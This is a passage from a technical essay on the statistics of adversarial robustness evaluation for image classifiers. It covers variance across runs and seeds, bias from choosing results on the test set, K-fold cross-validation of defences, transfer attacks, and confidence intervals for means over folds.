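DeepSec, the platform that averaged its results over attacks and threat models, also published no error bars. Carlini ran DeepSec's version of FGSM 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 6.8 points. If a second attack varies as much, the difference between single runs of the two has a standard deviation of 6.8 × √2, or 9.6 points. A gap of up to about 19 points, or two standard deviations, could then be due to chance. Carlini concludes that many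 of DeepSec's comparisons between pairs of attacks would not be statistically significant.

A spread this large is odd because FGSM takes one step along one gradient and involves no randomness. Carlini doesn't explain what changed between runs, but randomly chosen images or an added random starting point could cause the spread.

More runs would have made the average more precise but would not have corrected it. Sixteen runs already estimate the mean to within about 3.6 percentage points either way. But Carlini's implementation of FGSM succeeded 66% of the time on DeepSec's own digit classifier, compared with the 30.4% the platform had reported.

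Measured accuracy under attack can vary little between runs and still be far too high. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 test images have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, and an attack with a random start finds each one with 80% probability. A single run gives an accuracy of about 60%, but the true figure is 50%. Further runs differ from the first by about 0.3 points. Counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly in every run lowers the estimate to 52% with two runs and 50.4% with three. With real attacks, the estimate falls more slowly because an image that withstands one run tends to withstand the next.

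### The training images and the training seed

A network trained on a different sample of images would have a different robust accuracy, but benchmark results don't show this variation because nearly everyone trains on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Measuring it requires changing the training images, as K-fold cross-validation does, and not just the random seed.

The make-up of the training data affects robustness. In *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) trained networks on deliberately unbalanced versions of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. Their method's accuracy under PGD was 24.13% when the most common category had 5 times as many images as the rarest, and 16.65% when it had 50 times as many. Changing the balance this much alters the training data far more than drawing a new sample of the same size and balance, so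 these results can't be used to estimate how much accuracy would vary between such samples.

The effect of the seed is easier to measure. In adversarial training, the seed sets the initial parameters, the order of the images, and the random starting points of the attacks that the network trains against.

### Ten networks that differ only in their seeds

For *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ten to sort images of the surface of Mars into frost and no frost. Within each group, the networks differed only in their seeds.

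For each network, Le and Cao took the first 100 test images and tried to prove that no change within an ℓ∞ limit would alter the network's answer. They used α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition for such provers every year from 2021 to 2025, and allowed it five minutes per image.

They also split the 100 images in half and checked whether the networks that did well on the first 50 also did well on the other 50. A correlation of 100% would mean that the scores on one half perfectly predict the scores on the other.

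| Dataset | Budget | Mean share certified | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 83.4% |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 41.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 31.1% |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 45.5% |
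| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 57.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 73.3% |

The networks hardly differed in ordinary accuracy, which had a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 points on the Mars images. But the best and worst MNIST networks were 83 points apart in certified robustness.

Correlations above 96% mean that the differences in the MNIST result come from the networks rather than from which 100 images came first, so testing more images would not remove them.

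The Mars result is harder to interpret. At the 0.0005 budget, the binomial standard error for 100 images is 4.7 points, close to the observed deviation of 4.9. All the networks were tested on the same images, so the deviation due to chance is smaller than 4.7 points, but the low correlations suggest that it is still large. A correlation of 31.1% between halves implies that about half the variance in the full scores comes from lasting differences between networks, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. This estimate is uncertain because, with only ten networks, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −40% to 79%.

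Le and Cao collected the largest gain in certified robustness reported in each of 11 papers, none of which gave a confidence interval. The gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all smaller than the largest deviation on either dataset, so Le and Cao call such results "likely unconvincing". They also argue against keeping the network with the luckiest seed, since its advantage may not carry over to new images.

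### Comparing the seed results with published gains

The measurements are useful, but they are not directly comparable with the published gains. Le and Cao gave their networks no robust training. Ordinary training penalises mistakes on the training images but does little to control how the network behaves on images close to them, whereas the methods in the 11 papers aim to make networks certifiably robust. The MNIST budgets are also tiny. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their digit network at 0.3, more than 40 times the budget at which the deviation reached 28.9 points.

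The rule for ending training also affects the comparison. Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached a threshold, 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on the Mars images. This forces the networks to have similar ordinary accuracy, so the rule itself produces part of the contrast between 0.057 and 28.9 points. It also lets some networks train longer than others, which may cause part of the spread in certified robustness.

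The choice of budgets matters most. Le and Cao chose a range in which the certified share falls from high to low. Where the curve is steep, a small difference in how large a change two networks can withstand becomes a large difference in the share certified:

$$\text{deviation in certified share}\approx\text{slope of the curve}\times\text{deviation in budget}$$

On MNIST, the mean share falls from 81.6% to 22.3% between budgets of 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the budget, which is 14% of 0.007. The Mars curve is much shallower relative to its budgets, so a deviation of only 5.9 points at 0.0006 corresponds to about 17% of the budget. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the networks' curves have the same shape, and because differences between networks flatten the average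 curve. But it suggests that seeds matter about equally on the two datasets, and that the deviation is much larger on MNIST mostly because its curve is steeper relative to the budget.

Some of the spread may also come from the prover, which can time out on images that have no adversarial example. Attacking the uncertified images would help show how much comes from real weaknesses.

The statistical test for the Mars networks is weak too. Le and Cao tested whether the true deviation exceeds 8.5 points, the second-largest published gain, and found p = 0.0456, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. They used the largest of six deviations, 11.8 points. The other five are between 4.9 and 6.3 points, smaller than five of the 11 published gains.

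The warning about lucky seeds matters less to someone who wants one good network than to someone comparing training methods. On MNIST, a network that did well on one half of the images almost always did well on the other, so picking the best network would have worked. Someone who only wants a good network can reasonably train ten and keep the best, provided they measure its robustness on images they didn't use to choose it.

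The 11 published gains still come without repeated runs or intervals, so a reader can't tell which of them are larger than the variation between seeds. Le and Cao are right to ask for those figures, even though their own networks are a poor guide to how large the variation will be.

### Repeated runs of robustly trained networks

Networks trained to be robust have varied far less in the studies that repeated the training. Cho and colleagues ran their method five times on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100 and got accuracies under PGD of 22.42%, 22.23%, 22.27%, 22.12% and 22.52%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points.

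Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand changes to 20 pixels. They used three seeds for each of four methods. Mean robust accuracy was between 61.2% and 65.5%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points. (One caption calls these figures variances. If that is right, the standard deviations are about 0.4 to 0.8.)

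Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their standard deviation is 0.7 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.4. If we assume the four methods are equally variable, pooling them gives a standard deviation of 0.6 points, with a range of about 0.4 to 1.1. That is still far below both 4.9 and 28.9.

The same researchers also show that robust training isn't always this stable. When they trained against a single-step version of the attack without stabilising techniques, ordinary accuracy fluctuated widely during training, and the network ended with 0.0% robust accuracy. The small deviations come from methods that avoid this collapse. A method close to collapse could vary much more, with some seeds failing and others not.

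Certified robustness can also be stable across seeds. In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) trained classifiers with seven methods, using five seeds for each. These classifiers take a vote over many noisy copies of each image, and the size of the majority gives an ℓ2 radius within which the answer provably can't change. Across seeds, the standard deviation of the average radius was less than 0.5% of the mean for every method on MNIST, and between 0.4% and 4% on a 2,000-image subset of the CIFAR-10 test set.

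These figures are for average radius, not certified share, so they can't be compared directly with the 28.9 points. But the conversion above put the spread of Le and Cao's MNIST networks at about 14% of the budget, which is a similar kind of quantity. On this rough scale, Le and Cao's networks varied about 30 times as much as those of Jeong and colleagues. The conversion already accounts for steepness, so steepness can't explain the gap. Robust training probably explains much of it, although the two studies also differ in architecture, distance measure and method of proof.

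To settle whether robust training explains the small deviations in the other studies, researchers could train ten ordinary and ten robust networks with the same architecture for the same number of passes through the data, then plot each network's certified share against the budget, using the same prover throughout. If it does, the robust networks' curves will lie closer together than the ordinary networks' curves. If both sets are equally spread out, the small deviations must have come from how those studies measured robustness. Le and Cao call their work preliminary and plan to test more seeds and architectures, but a comparison with robustly trained networks would add more than either.

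For now, a reasonable guess for the seed deviation of a stable adversarial training method is about half a point to one point. Variances from independent sources add, so with 10,000 test images near 50% accuracy, a seed deviation of 0.7 points and a sampling error of 0.5 give a total of about 0.9. With 1,000 images the total is about 1.7, nearly all of it from the images, so adding images to a small test set helps more than adding seeds. If two methods each have one training run and a seed deviation of 0.7, the seeds alone could produce a gap of almost two points between them.

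### Choices made by looking at the test set

The remaining source of variation is the researcher, who may use test results to choose when to stop training, which settings to use or which seed to report. The choice of when to stop has an unusually large effect in adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that after a certain point, further training keeps reducing the loss under attack on the training images but raises it on the test images. This is known as robust overfitting, and ordinary deep learning shows surprisingly little overfitting of this kind.

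Early stopping addresses this by keeping a copy of the network from before the decline. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, it cut the error rate under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. Rice and colleagues also found that with early stopping, the original PGD adversarial training matched the best methods of the time. Some of the apparent progress since Mądry and colleagues' work may therefore have come from differences in when researchers stopped training.

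Results from Cho and colleagues show how the stopping point can change a ranking. They report each network at its best epoch (one pass through the training data), judged by accuracy under PGD, and at its last. On an unbalanced CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was:

| Training method | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 27.57% | 25.81% |
| TRADES | 27.01% | 26.45% |
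| RoBal | 28.83% | 25.00% |
| REAT | 32.45% | 26.68% |
| The method of Cho and colleagues | 34.32% | 33.74% |

RoBal is ahead of TRADES by 1.8 points at the best epoch but behind it by 1.5 at the last. REAT's lead over TRADES shrinks from 5.4 points at the best epoch to 0.2 at the last. Neither epoch is the correct choice in general, but comparing one method's best epoch with another's last would be badly unfair.

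Stopping early is legitimate, but picking the epoch on the test images and then reporting accuracy on the same images biases the result upward, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be one that chance has raised. If ten equally robust networks have independent errors of 0.5 points, the highest score will be on average about 0.8 points above their true accuracy. The bias is smaller for networks from neighbouring epochs, because they are nearly identical and are tested on the same images, so their errors mostly coincide. It probably doesn't explain much of the 2.7-point improvement that Rice and colleagues found.

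Choosing among seeds is riskier because the networks differ more. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.7 points, the best of ten runs will score about 1.1 points above the average run. A researcher who reports that run as typical overstates the method's score by about that much.

To avoid this bias, a researcher can set aside some training images as a validation set, attack the network on them after each epoch, and use the results to choose the epoch and settings. The researcher then uses the test images only for the final measurement. This leaves fewer images for training and takes extra computation. Accuracy measured on 1,000 validation images also has a standard error of 1.6 points when the accuracy is 50%. This error matters less than its size suggests, because every epoch is tested on the same validation images, and a poor choice of epoch makes the network worse without making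 the reported number too high.

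## K-fold cross-validation of a robustness evaluation

A validation set lets the evaluator choose the epoch without using the test images, but the result still depends on one training set and one test set. K-fold cross-validation varies both by repeating the whole evaluation K times, from fitting the defence to attacking the finished model, with a different part of the data held out each time.

### The procedure

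1. **Fix the rules.** State the threat model, the attacks that every model will face and the rule for choosing the defence's settings.
2. **Divide the data.** Shuffle the examples and deal them into K folds of equal size, with a similar mix of categories in each. If there are enough examples, first set some aside as a final test set outside all the folds.
3. **Hold out one fold.** Split the other K − 1 folds into a fitting part and a validation part.
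4. **Train and tune.** Train the model with its defence on the fitting part, once for each candidate setting. Attack it on the validation part after each epoch, and keep the setting and epoch with the highest accuracy under attack.
5. **Freeze the model and attack it.** Run every attack on every held-out example, including attacks designed for this defence.
6. **Score.** Count an example as robust only if the model classifies it correctly both unaltered and under every attack.
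7. **Rotate.** Return to step 3 until every fold has had its turn. Report the K robust accuracies, their mean and their standard deviation.

In symbols, F_k is the set of examples in fold k and f_k is the model trained without them. As before, s_a is 1 if the example survives attack a and 0 otherwise, here with "no change" counted as one of the attacks. Then

$$\mathrm{RA}_k=\frac{1}{|F_k|}\sum_{i\in F_k}\min_a s_a(x_i;f_k),\qquad \overline{\mathrm{RA}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{RA}_k$$

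The tuning in step 4 is nested because it uses a second division of the data within the first. The K models may end up with different settings. This is acceptable because the mean then describes the training method together with its tuning rule.

The validation attack can use less compute than the final one. For example, *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) used ordinary PGD on the validation set to decide when to stop training, and kept Auto-PGD and AutoAttack for the finished models. A weak validation attack may lead to a worse choice of epoch, but it can't inflate the final robustness estimate if the final attack is strong.

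### What each fold needs for itself

Anything that learns from data has to start again in each fold, and so does any attack that depends on the model's parameters.

| Step | What goes wrong if the folds share it |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing fitted to data, such as a network that cleans images | The held-out images help to shape the defence |
| Adversarial training | The model has already learned to resist attacks on the held-out images |
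| Choice of settings and epoch | The choice favours whatever happened to do well on the held-out images |
| Threshold of a detector that rejects suspicious inputs | Detectors from different folds score on different scales, so the threshold rejects too many inputs or too few |
| Adaptive attack | The attack is aimed at another model and misses adversarial examples |

The harm from sharing a step across folds depends on the step. The average colour of 50,000 images barely changes if a fifth of them are left out, so sharing it is harmless in practice. But sharing the adversarial training can ruin the result. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under PGD was 47% on test images and about 97% on training images. If a tenth of the held-out images had also been training images, the measured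 accuracy would have been 0.9 × 47 + 0.1 × 97 = 52%, five points too high. An evaluator who downloads a robust network trained on the whole dataset and fine-tunes it for each fold risks a larger error, because every held-out image was in the network's original training data.

Some defences rely on a secret, such as a random key. Carlini and colleagues accept this only if the defender can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't extract it through queries. The evaluator should therefore draw a new secret for each fold and keep it from the attacker.

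An evaluator can reuse the design of an adaptive attack from one fold to the next, including its loss function and its way around a broken gradient, but the altered images have to be generated afresh for each model. If the evaluator saves time by altering every image once, against the first fold's model, and then tests all K models on the results, the other K − 1 models get only a transfer test, the same shortcut that Carlini criticised in DeepSec. The first model would probably look the least robust, and a reader might wrongly attribute this to its training images. Saved images can safely be added to a fresh white-box attack, since under worst-case scoring they can only expose more failures.

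### The attacker may tune on held-out inputs

In ordinary machine learning, nobody may use the test data before the final measurement. In a robustness evaluation, this rule applies to the defender but usually not to the attacker.

The reason is that robust accuracy is defined by the worst permitted change to each input separately. An attacker who tries one loss after another on a single held-out image until something works is therefore following the definition. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) make the same point about access to the data in *Adversarial Example Games*, noting that an attacker needs an example in order to corrupt it. The attacker may also know the correct label and use different settings for every image. Anyone can check that a successful altered image is within the budget, so extra tuning only moves the estimate closer to the truth. Carlini and colleagues even consider tuning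 a duty, because default settings suit the defences on which earlier researchers developed them.

Tuning a defense on the held-out images has the opposite effect and biases measured robustness upward, just as choosing an epoch or a seed on the test set does.

The attacker's freedom has limits when the threat model restricts more than the size of the change:

- If the defence is random, the evaluator has to score the finished attack on fresh draws, so that lucky attempts don't count.
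- If the attacker has a query budget, queries spent on tuning count towards it.
- If the attacker must commit to one change for all images before seeing them, the attack is itself a fitted model. Its success on the images used to fit it will overstate its success on new ones.

In practice, the same research group often builds the defence and attacks it, so what it learns from the attack can influence the defence. Suppose the attack on the first fold reveals a weak detector, and the group redesigns the detector before continuing. The first fold's images have now influenced the defence. Most of them will be training images in the remaining folds anyway, but the first fold's score no longer counts as a clean test. The problem is worse after a full rotation, because every image has been held out once and the group has seen how the defence failed on all of them. Only the final test set from step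 2 can give the redesigned defence a fair test.

### Transfer attacks from one split to another

Researchers can also use separately trained models to study an attacker who has no access to the target. Bose and colleagues randomly divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 into splits of 10,000 examples and trained a classifier on each. They used one classifier as the substitute, built adversarial examples on it, and tested them on the classifiers from all the other splits. They repeated this with a different substitute and averaged the success rates over all the pairings. None of the classifiers had been trained on the attacked images.

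This design shows how much an attack's success depends on the particular substitute, which a test with one substitute and one target can't show. The best attack on CIFAR-10 was the paper's own method, AEG, a network that learns to alter images while a classifier learns to resist it. It fooled the targets 87.0% of the time, with a 95% interval of ±2.1 points.

In a second experiment, the substitute and the targets were trained on the same data. The table compares the two experiments for the case where the substitute and targets were all ResNet-18 networks and the budget was about 8/255. The last four attacks in the table are earlier methods.

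| Attack | Separate training data | Same training data |
|---|---|---|
| AEG | 87.0% | 97.1% |
| DI-Attack | 84.0% | 90.2% |
| SGM-Attack | 60.5% | 79.5% |
| MI-Attack | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| TID-Attack | 9.1% | 26.5% |

Every attack did better when the models shared their data. The comparison is rough, because the second column counts all errors, including the 13.1% of images that the targets misclassified without any attack. With those images removed from the second column, every attack still did better with shared data, by about 5 to 16 points. The targets in the second experiment also had more training data, which may explain part of the difference.

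The models from a K-fold rotation are a poor replacement for Bose's splits. With five folds, any two models share three of their four training folds, so a transfer test between them simulates an attacker who has most of the target's training data. The images held out from one model were also training images for all the others. An adversarially trained substitute resists almost every attack on its own training images (97% in Schmidt's results), so adversarial examples built from those images may be weak. An evaluator can avoid this second problem by training the substitute only on the target's K − 1 folds, or on outside data, so that the held-out images are new to both models.

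### What the average over folds estimates

Someone deploying a model wants to know that model's error. A researcher comparing training methods cares more about the average error of the models a method would produce from many samples of the same size. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, asked which of these two quantities cross-validation estimates.

They proved an answer for one case, a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares to data with normally distributed noise of constant variance, with squared error as the loss. For given feature values, the cross-validation estimate is then statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. This is because the true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals (the differences between observed and fitted outcomes), and the coefficients and residuals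 are independent.

Suppose two analysts have datasets with the same feature values but different outcomes. Neither has any reason to prefer their own cross-validation result to the other's as an estimate of their own model's error. Cross-validation instead tracks the average error of models trained on different samples. As the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the error of the analyst's own model falls to zero. If the number of features stays fixed while the data grow, the average error and the error of that particular model become so close that the distinction stops mattering.

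If all the models a method produces have nearly the same error, an estimate of their average error is also a good estimate for each of them, including the model in hand. But it can't show whether that model is better or worse than average.

Applying this to robust accuracy is an inference, because the theorem doesn't cover neural networks, classification or attacks, and its main step has no obvious counterpart there. Bates and colleagues cite earlier observations from outside the linear case that cross-validation gives little information about the error of the specific model. A simpler argument, which doesn't need the theorem, applies to deployed classifiers. If a company cross-validates a defence and then trains a final model on all the data, it deploys a model that nobody has attacked.

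This matters more when the models vary widely. For a stable adversarial training method, the average over folds should be a fair estimate of a new model's robustness, provided that changing the training images adds little to the small variation between seeds. For networks as variable as Le and Cao's digit classifiers, the average would be almost useless for this purpose.

A claim about a deployed model therefore requires an attack on that model, using its own gradients, on images it didn't train on. The company could instead deploy one of the K models, chosen before anyone sees the scores, and report that model's result on its held-out fold. It couldn't report such a result for a combination of all K models, because each image in the folds was used to train K − 1 of them.

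### Training on less of the data

Even as an estimate of the average, the result over folds is slightly off target, because each model trains on only part of the data. Write R(n) for the average true robust accuracy of the models that a method produces from n examples, and m for the number of examples in K − 1 folds. The expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\overline{\mathrm{RA}}\big]=R(n)-\underbrace{\big[R(n)-R(m)\big]}_{\text{training-size bias}}+\ \text{average attack error},\qquad m=\frac{K-1}{K}\,n$$

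The training set size m is 80% of the data with five folds and 90% with ten. If the evaluator sets aside a tenth of the training folds for validation, the five-fold figure drops to 72%, unless the evaluator retrains on all K − 1 folds after choosing the settings.

More training data usually improves robustness, so this bias makes a method look less robust than it would be with all the data. (Bates and colleagues write that the cross-validated error is typically smaller than the full-data error, which looks like a slip for "larger".) Attack error makes the method look more robust, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

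In simple statistical models with a fixed number of parameters, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes negligible. The bias may matter more for robust accuracy, because robustness seems to need more data than ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness needs more data in a simple model with two categories. Each example is a centre, +θ for one category and −θ for the other, plus random noise. The centre has d coordinates, each about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate is much larger, about d^(1/4) times a small constant, so the classifier has to combine many coordinates.

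Suppose the classifier reverses the sign of the training examples from the second category and uses the average of all n examples as its weights. A new example from the first category then has a score of about d. Noise rarely changes the sign of this score, even when n = 1, so a single training example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, just as in the three-feature example. When n is small, each weight is mostly leftover noise of size d^(1/4)/√n. The sum over d weights is then about d^(5/4)/√n. Leaving out constants, the classifier survives if

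$$\varepsilon\,\frac{d^{5/4}}{\sqrt n}<d,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad n>\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm gets about half the attacked inputs wrong, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

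The size of the gap between ordinary and robust learning depends on the data. In a second model, where every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier can round each altered feature back to the nearer value. This undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images a robust network needed. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. *It Is All About Data* (2023) surveys later work on the gap, including methods meant to close it.

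Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of three image collections. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under PGD did. At sizes between those two points, dropping a fifth of the data would lower robust accuracy but leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. The same is probably true of CIFAR-10, given that robust accuracy is 50 points lower on test images than on training images.

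A rough calculation can estimate the size of the bias. If robust accuracy rises by 3 points each time the data double, going from 80% to 100% of the data adds 3 × log₂(1.25), or about 1 point, and going from 90% to 100% adds about half a point. If ordinary accuracy rises by 1 point per doubling, the corresponding figures are about 0.3 and 0.15 points. An evaluator can also measure the bias for a particular defence directly by training several models on 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and several on all 50,000, then attacking all the models on the official test images.

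The bias matters less when comparing two defences, because both train on the same reduced data. But it cancels only if both would gain equally from more data, and a defence that needs a lot of data will look worse in five-fold cross-validation than it would if trained on the full dataset.

### Published evaluations with folds

"Robustness evaluation" can also mean testing whether accuracy stays similar from fold to fold. *FDA-YOLO*, a study of a system that detects ripe tomatoes, uses the phrase this way for its five-fold evaluation on 804 photographs, which includes no attacks.

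Other studies do attack their models but repeat the training with new seeds rather than new splits. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, trained four small networks on seven medical image collections, with five seeds each and the same validation and test images throughout. They suggest that a single split isn't driving the differences, because the rankings were consistent across collections. Having seven different test sets gives this some support, but the best network under attack varied from one collection to the next, and new seeds can't show whether a ranking within one collection would hold on new test images. New seeds also don't enlarge the test set. *CÆNL* (2026), which tested networks from six seeds on 5,000 images, notes that repeated predictions on the same images don't become independent observations when pooled.

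In *RobMedNAS*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested networks that turn MRI scans into synthetic CT scans, varying the training data but keeping the test data fixed. They divided 72 patients into eight groups, trained eight networks that each held out a different group for early stopping, and attacked all eight with FGSM on the same seven test patients. Comparing these networks with 11 runs that differed only in their seeds isolates the effect of the training patients. The architecture they found by automated search was less sensitive to the choice of training patients than a hand-designed one.

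The search broke the rule for defenders, because Zhang and colleagues ran it 15 times and kept the architecture that was most robust on the seven test patients. Under attack, its synthetic bone overlapped the real bone with a score of 0.712 (1 is perfect), against 0.539 for the hand-designed network. But the best of 15 randomly chosen architectures, picked in the same way, reached 0.651. Picking the best of 15 could therefore account for much of the gain, and there is no way to tell from the same seven patients how much of that was luck. Rotating the training groups doesn't help, since the test patients never change.

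Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, come much closer to the full procedure. Their defence adds a penalty during training whenever a small random change to an image changes the network's internal representation of the image too much. They trained networks with and without the penalty and gave each network three alternative final classifiers, for a total of six models per fold. One of these classifiers, GLVQ, compares the image with a typical example, or prototype, of each category.

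They divided the official training images of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten easy categories from ImageNet) into five folds. For CIFAR-10, this left 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing in each round. For every fold, they trained new networks, refitted the final classifiers on the training folds, and ran FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack on the held-out images. Training always lasted 50 epochs, so nobody could pick an epoch that happened to give good results.

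On MNIST, the GLVQ model with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20, while every model without the penalty fell to about zero. Five folds were hardly needed to establish a difference that large. The model is still much less robust than Mądry's adversarially trained network, which kept 89.3% at ε = 0.3.

The folds are more informative about smaller effects. On unaltered MNIST images, the standard deviation across folds for the ordinary linear model was 0.10 points. Testing on different sets of 12,000 images would by itself produce a deviation of about 0.12, so the five networks may have been equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, the GLVQ model with the penalty had a deviation of 1.20 points, while the choice of test images would produce about 0.4, so most of the spread must come from differences between the trained networks. Without the penalty, the deviation was 0.53. This suggests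 that the penalty made training less stable, but five folds give only a rough estimate, and Imagenette shows no such pattern.

Khan and colleagues departed from the ideal procedure by calculating the colour averages from all the images, including the held-out ones, though this hardly matters. More seriously, they chose the penalty's settings only once, using some of the images that later served as held-out folds. This could favour the models with the penalty, since the others had no such settings to tune. The effect is probably small, because they chose the settings mostly based on the training losses and accuracy on unaltered images.

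The attacks are the weakest part. PGD used a single random start, and Khan and colleagues left AutoAttack for future work, so the reported accuracies could be well above the true ones. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, was also unstable. On Imagenette, the penalty raised the average change needed to fool the GLVQ model by 0.027, from 0.387 to 0.414. But the figure for the ordinary linear model, which has no penalty, moved by 0.10 between two runs of the experiment, from 0.36 to 0.46, so the smaller gain is weak evidence that the penalty helps.

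Khan and colleagues also disclose a mistake in their preliminary experiments. Their attack maximised a loss that included the defence's own penalty, which weakened the attack and made the models look much more robust than they were. Later tests showed that the changes allowed in those experiments were so large that the penalty would have had almost no effect on training. The apparent benefit therefore probably came almost entirely from the attack error, which cross-validation would not have exposed.

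## Confidence intervals and comparisons across folds

Even if the attack finds every adversarial example, a mean over folds needs a margin of error. Suppose a five-fold evaluation of a defence gives robust accuracies of 48%, 52%, 45%, 55% and 50%. The mean is 50% and the standard deviation is 3.8 points. If the five scores were independent, the standard error of the mean would be 3.8/√5, or 1.7 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 45% to 55%. This interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. But the scores aren't independent, so the interval is probably too narrow.

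### How the folds depend on each other

With five folds, any two models share three of their four training folds. If the shared images happen to be unusual, both models will do worse or both will do better. Each fold is also test data for one model and training data for the other four.

This second link is enough to make scores move together, even when the training sets don't overlap. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) gives an example with two folds and a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point. The data are a large cluster from one category and a small cluster from another. If the whole small cluster lands in one fold, the model trained on the other fold misclassifies every point in that cluster. The model trained on the fold with the small cluster may also make extra mistakes, because some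 points in the large cluster have a small-cluster point as their nearest neighbour. If the small cluster is split evenly between the folds, both models do better.

The variance of the mean over folds has three parts. Write n for the number of images, m for the number in each fold, and σ² for the variance of one image's 0-or-1 score. Let ω be the covariance between the scores of two images in the same fold, and γ the covariance between two images in different folds. Then

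$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\overline{\mathrm{RA}}\big)=\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2+\frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega+\frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

The ω term arises because the same model classifies every image in a fold, so a poorly trained model lowers all their scores together. The γ term comes from the correlation between scores in different folds, and both terms are usually positive.

Tiny covariances between scores can matter because there are so many pairs. With 1,000 images, five folds and 50% robust accuracy, σ² is 0.25, and the standard error is 1.6 points if the covariances ω and γ are zero. It rises to 2.7 points if each of the almost half a million pairs has a correlation of 0.002.

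Treating all n images as independent leaves out both ω and γ. For the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, the calculated standard error is then 0.2 points at 50% accuracy. If the training seed alone changes each network's accuracy by 0.7 points, the mean over five networks varies by another 0.3 points, and the true standard error is nearly twice the calculated one.

Treating the K fold scores as independent, as in the opening example, is better because the spread between folds includes the effect of ω. But the variance estimate is still too small, on average by exactly γ, because anything that raises or lowers all the fold scores together doesn't affect the differences between them.

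### Why one run can't reveal its own variance

*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no formula based only on the scores from a single cross-validation run gives the right variance on average for every possible distribution of the data.

One cross-validation run produces only one mean. If an unlucky dataset lowers all five fold scores by 3 points, they look just like the scores of a defence that is truly 3 points worse. Telling the two cases apart would require another dataset.

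To prove this, Bengio and Grandvalet first show that a suitable formula must be a weighted sum of products of pairs of scores. If μ is the expected score, the expected product of two scores is μ² plus their covariance (or plus σ², when a score is multiplied by itself). To match the variance above, the weights on σ², ω and γ must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But the variance doesn't contain μ², so the weights must also add up to 0 for μ² to cancel, and no set of weights can do both.

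The theorem does not rule out estimates that are slightly biased, or unbiased under extra assumptions. How much the missing term, γ, matters depends on the problem. In simulations with 30 features and ten folds, Bengio and Grandvalet found that γ contributed a lot to the variance in small samples and little in large ones. When they added occasional extreme outliers, it contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 examples per feature.

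### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues used a simulation to test the ordinary interval, which treats all the observations as independent. They generated 90 observations with 1,000 features, only four of which affected the category, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that favours using few features. The interval should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was about 2.65 times too small, so the interval needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

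Their remedy is nested cross-validation. (The name also covers the nested tuning described earlier, but here the inner loop measures uncertainty instead of choosing settings.) It works as follows:

1. Set one fold aside and cross-validate on the other K − 1 folds. This gives an estimate of accuracy.
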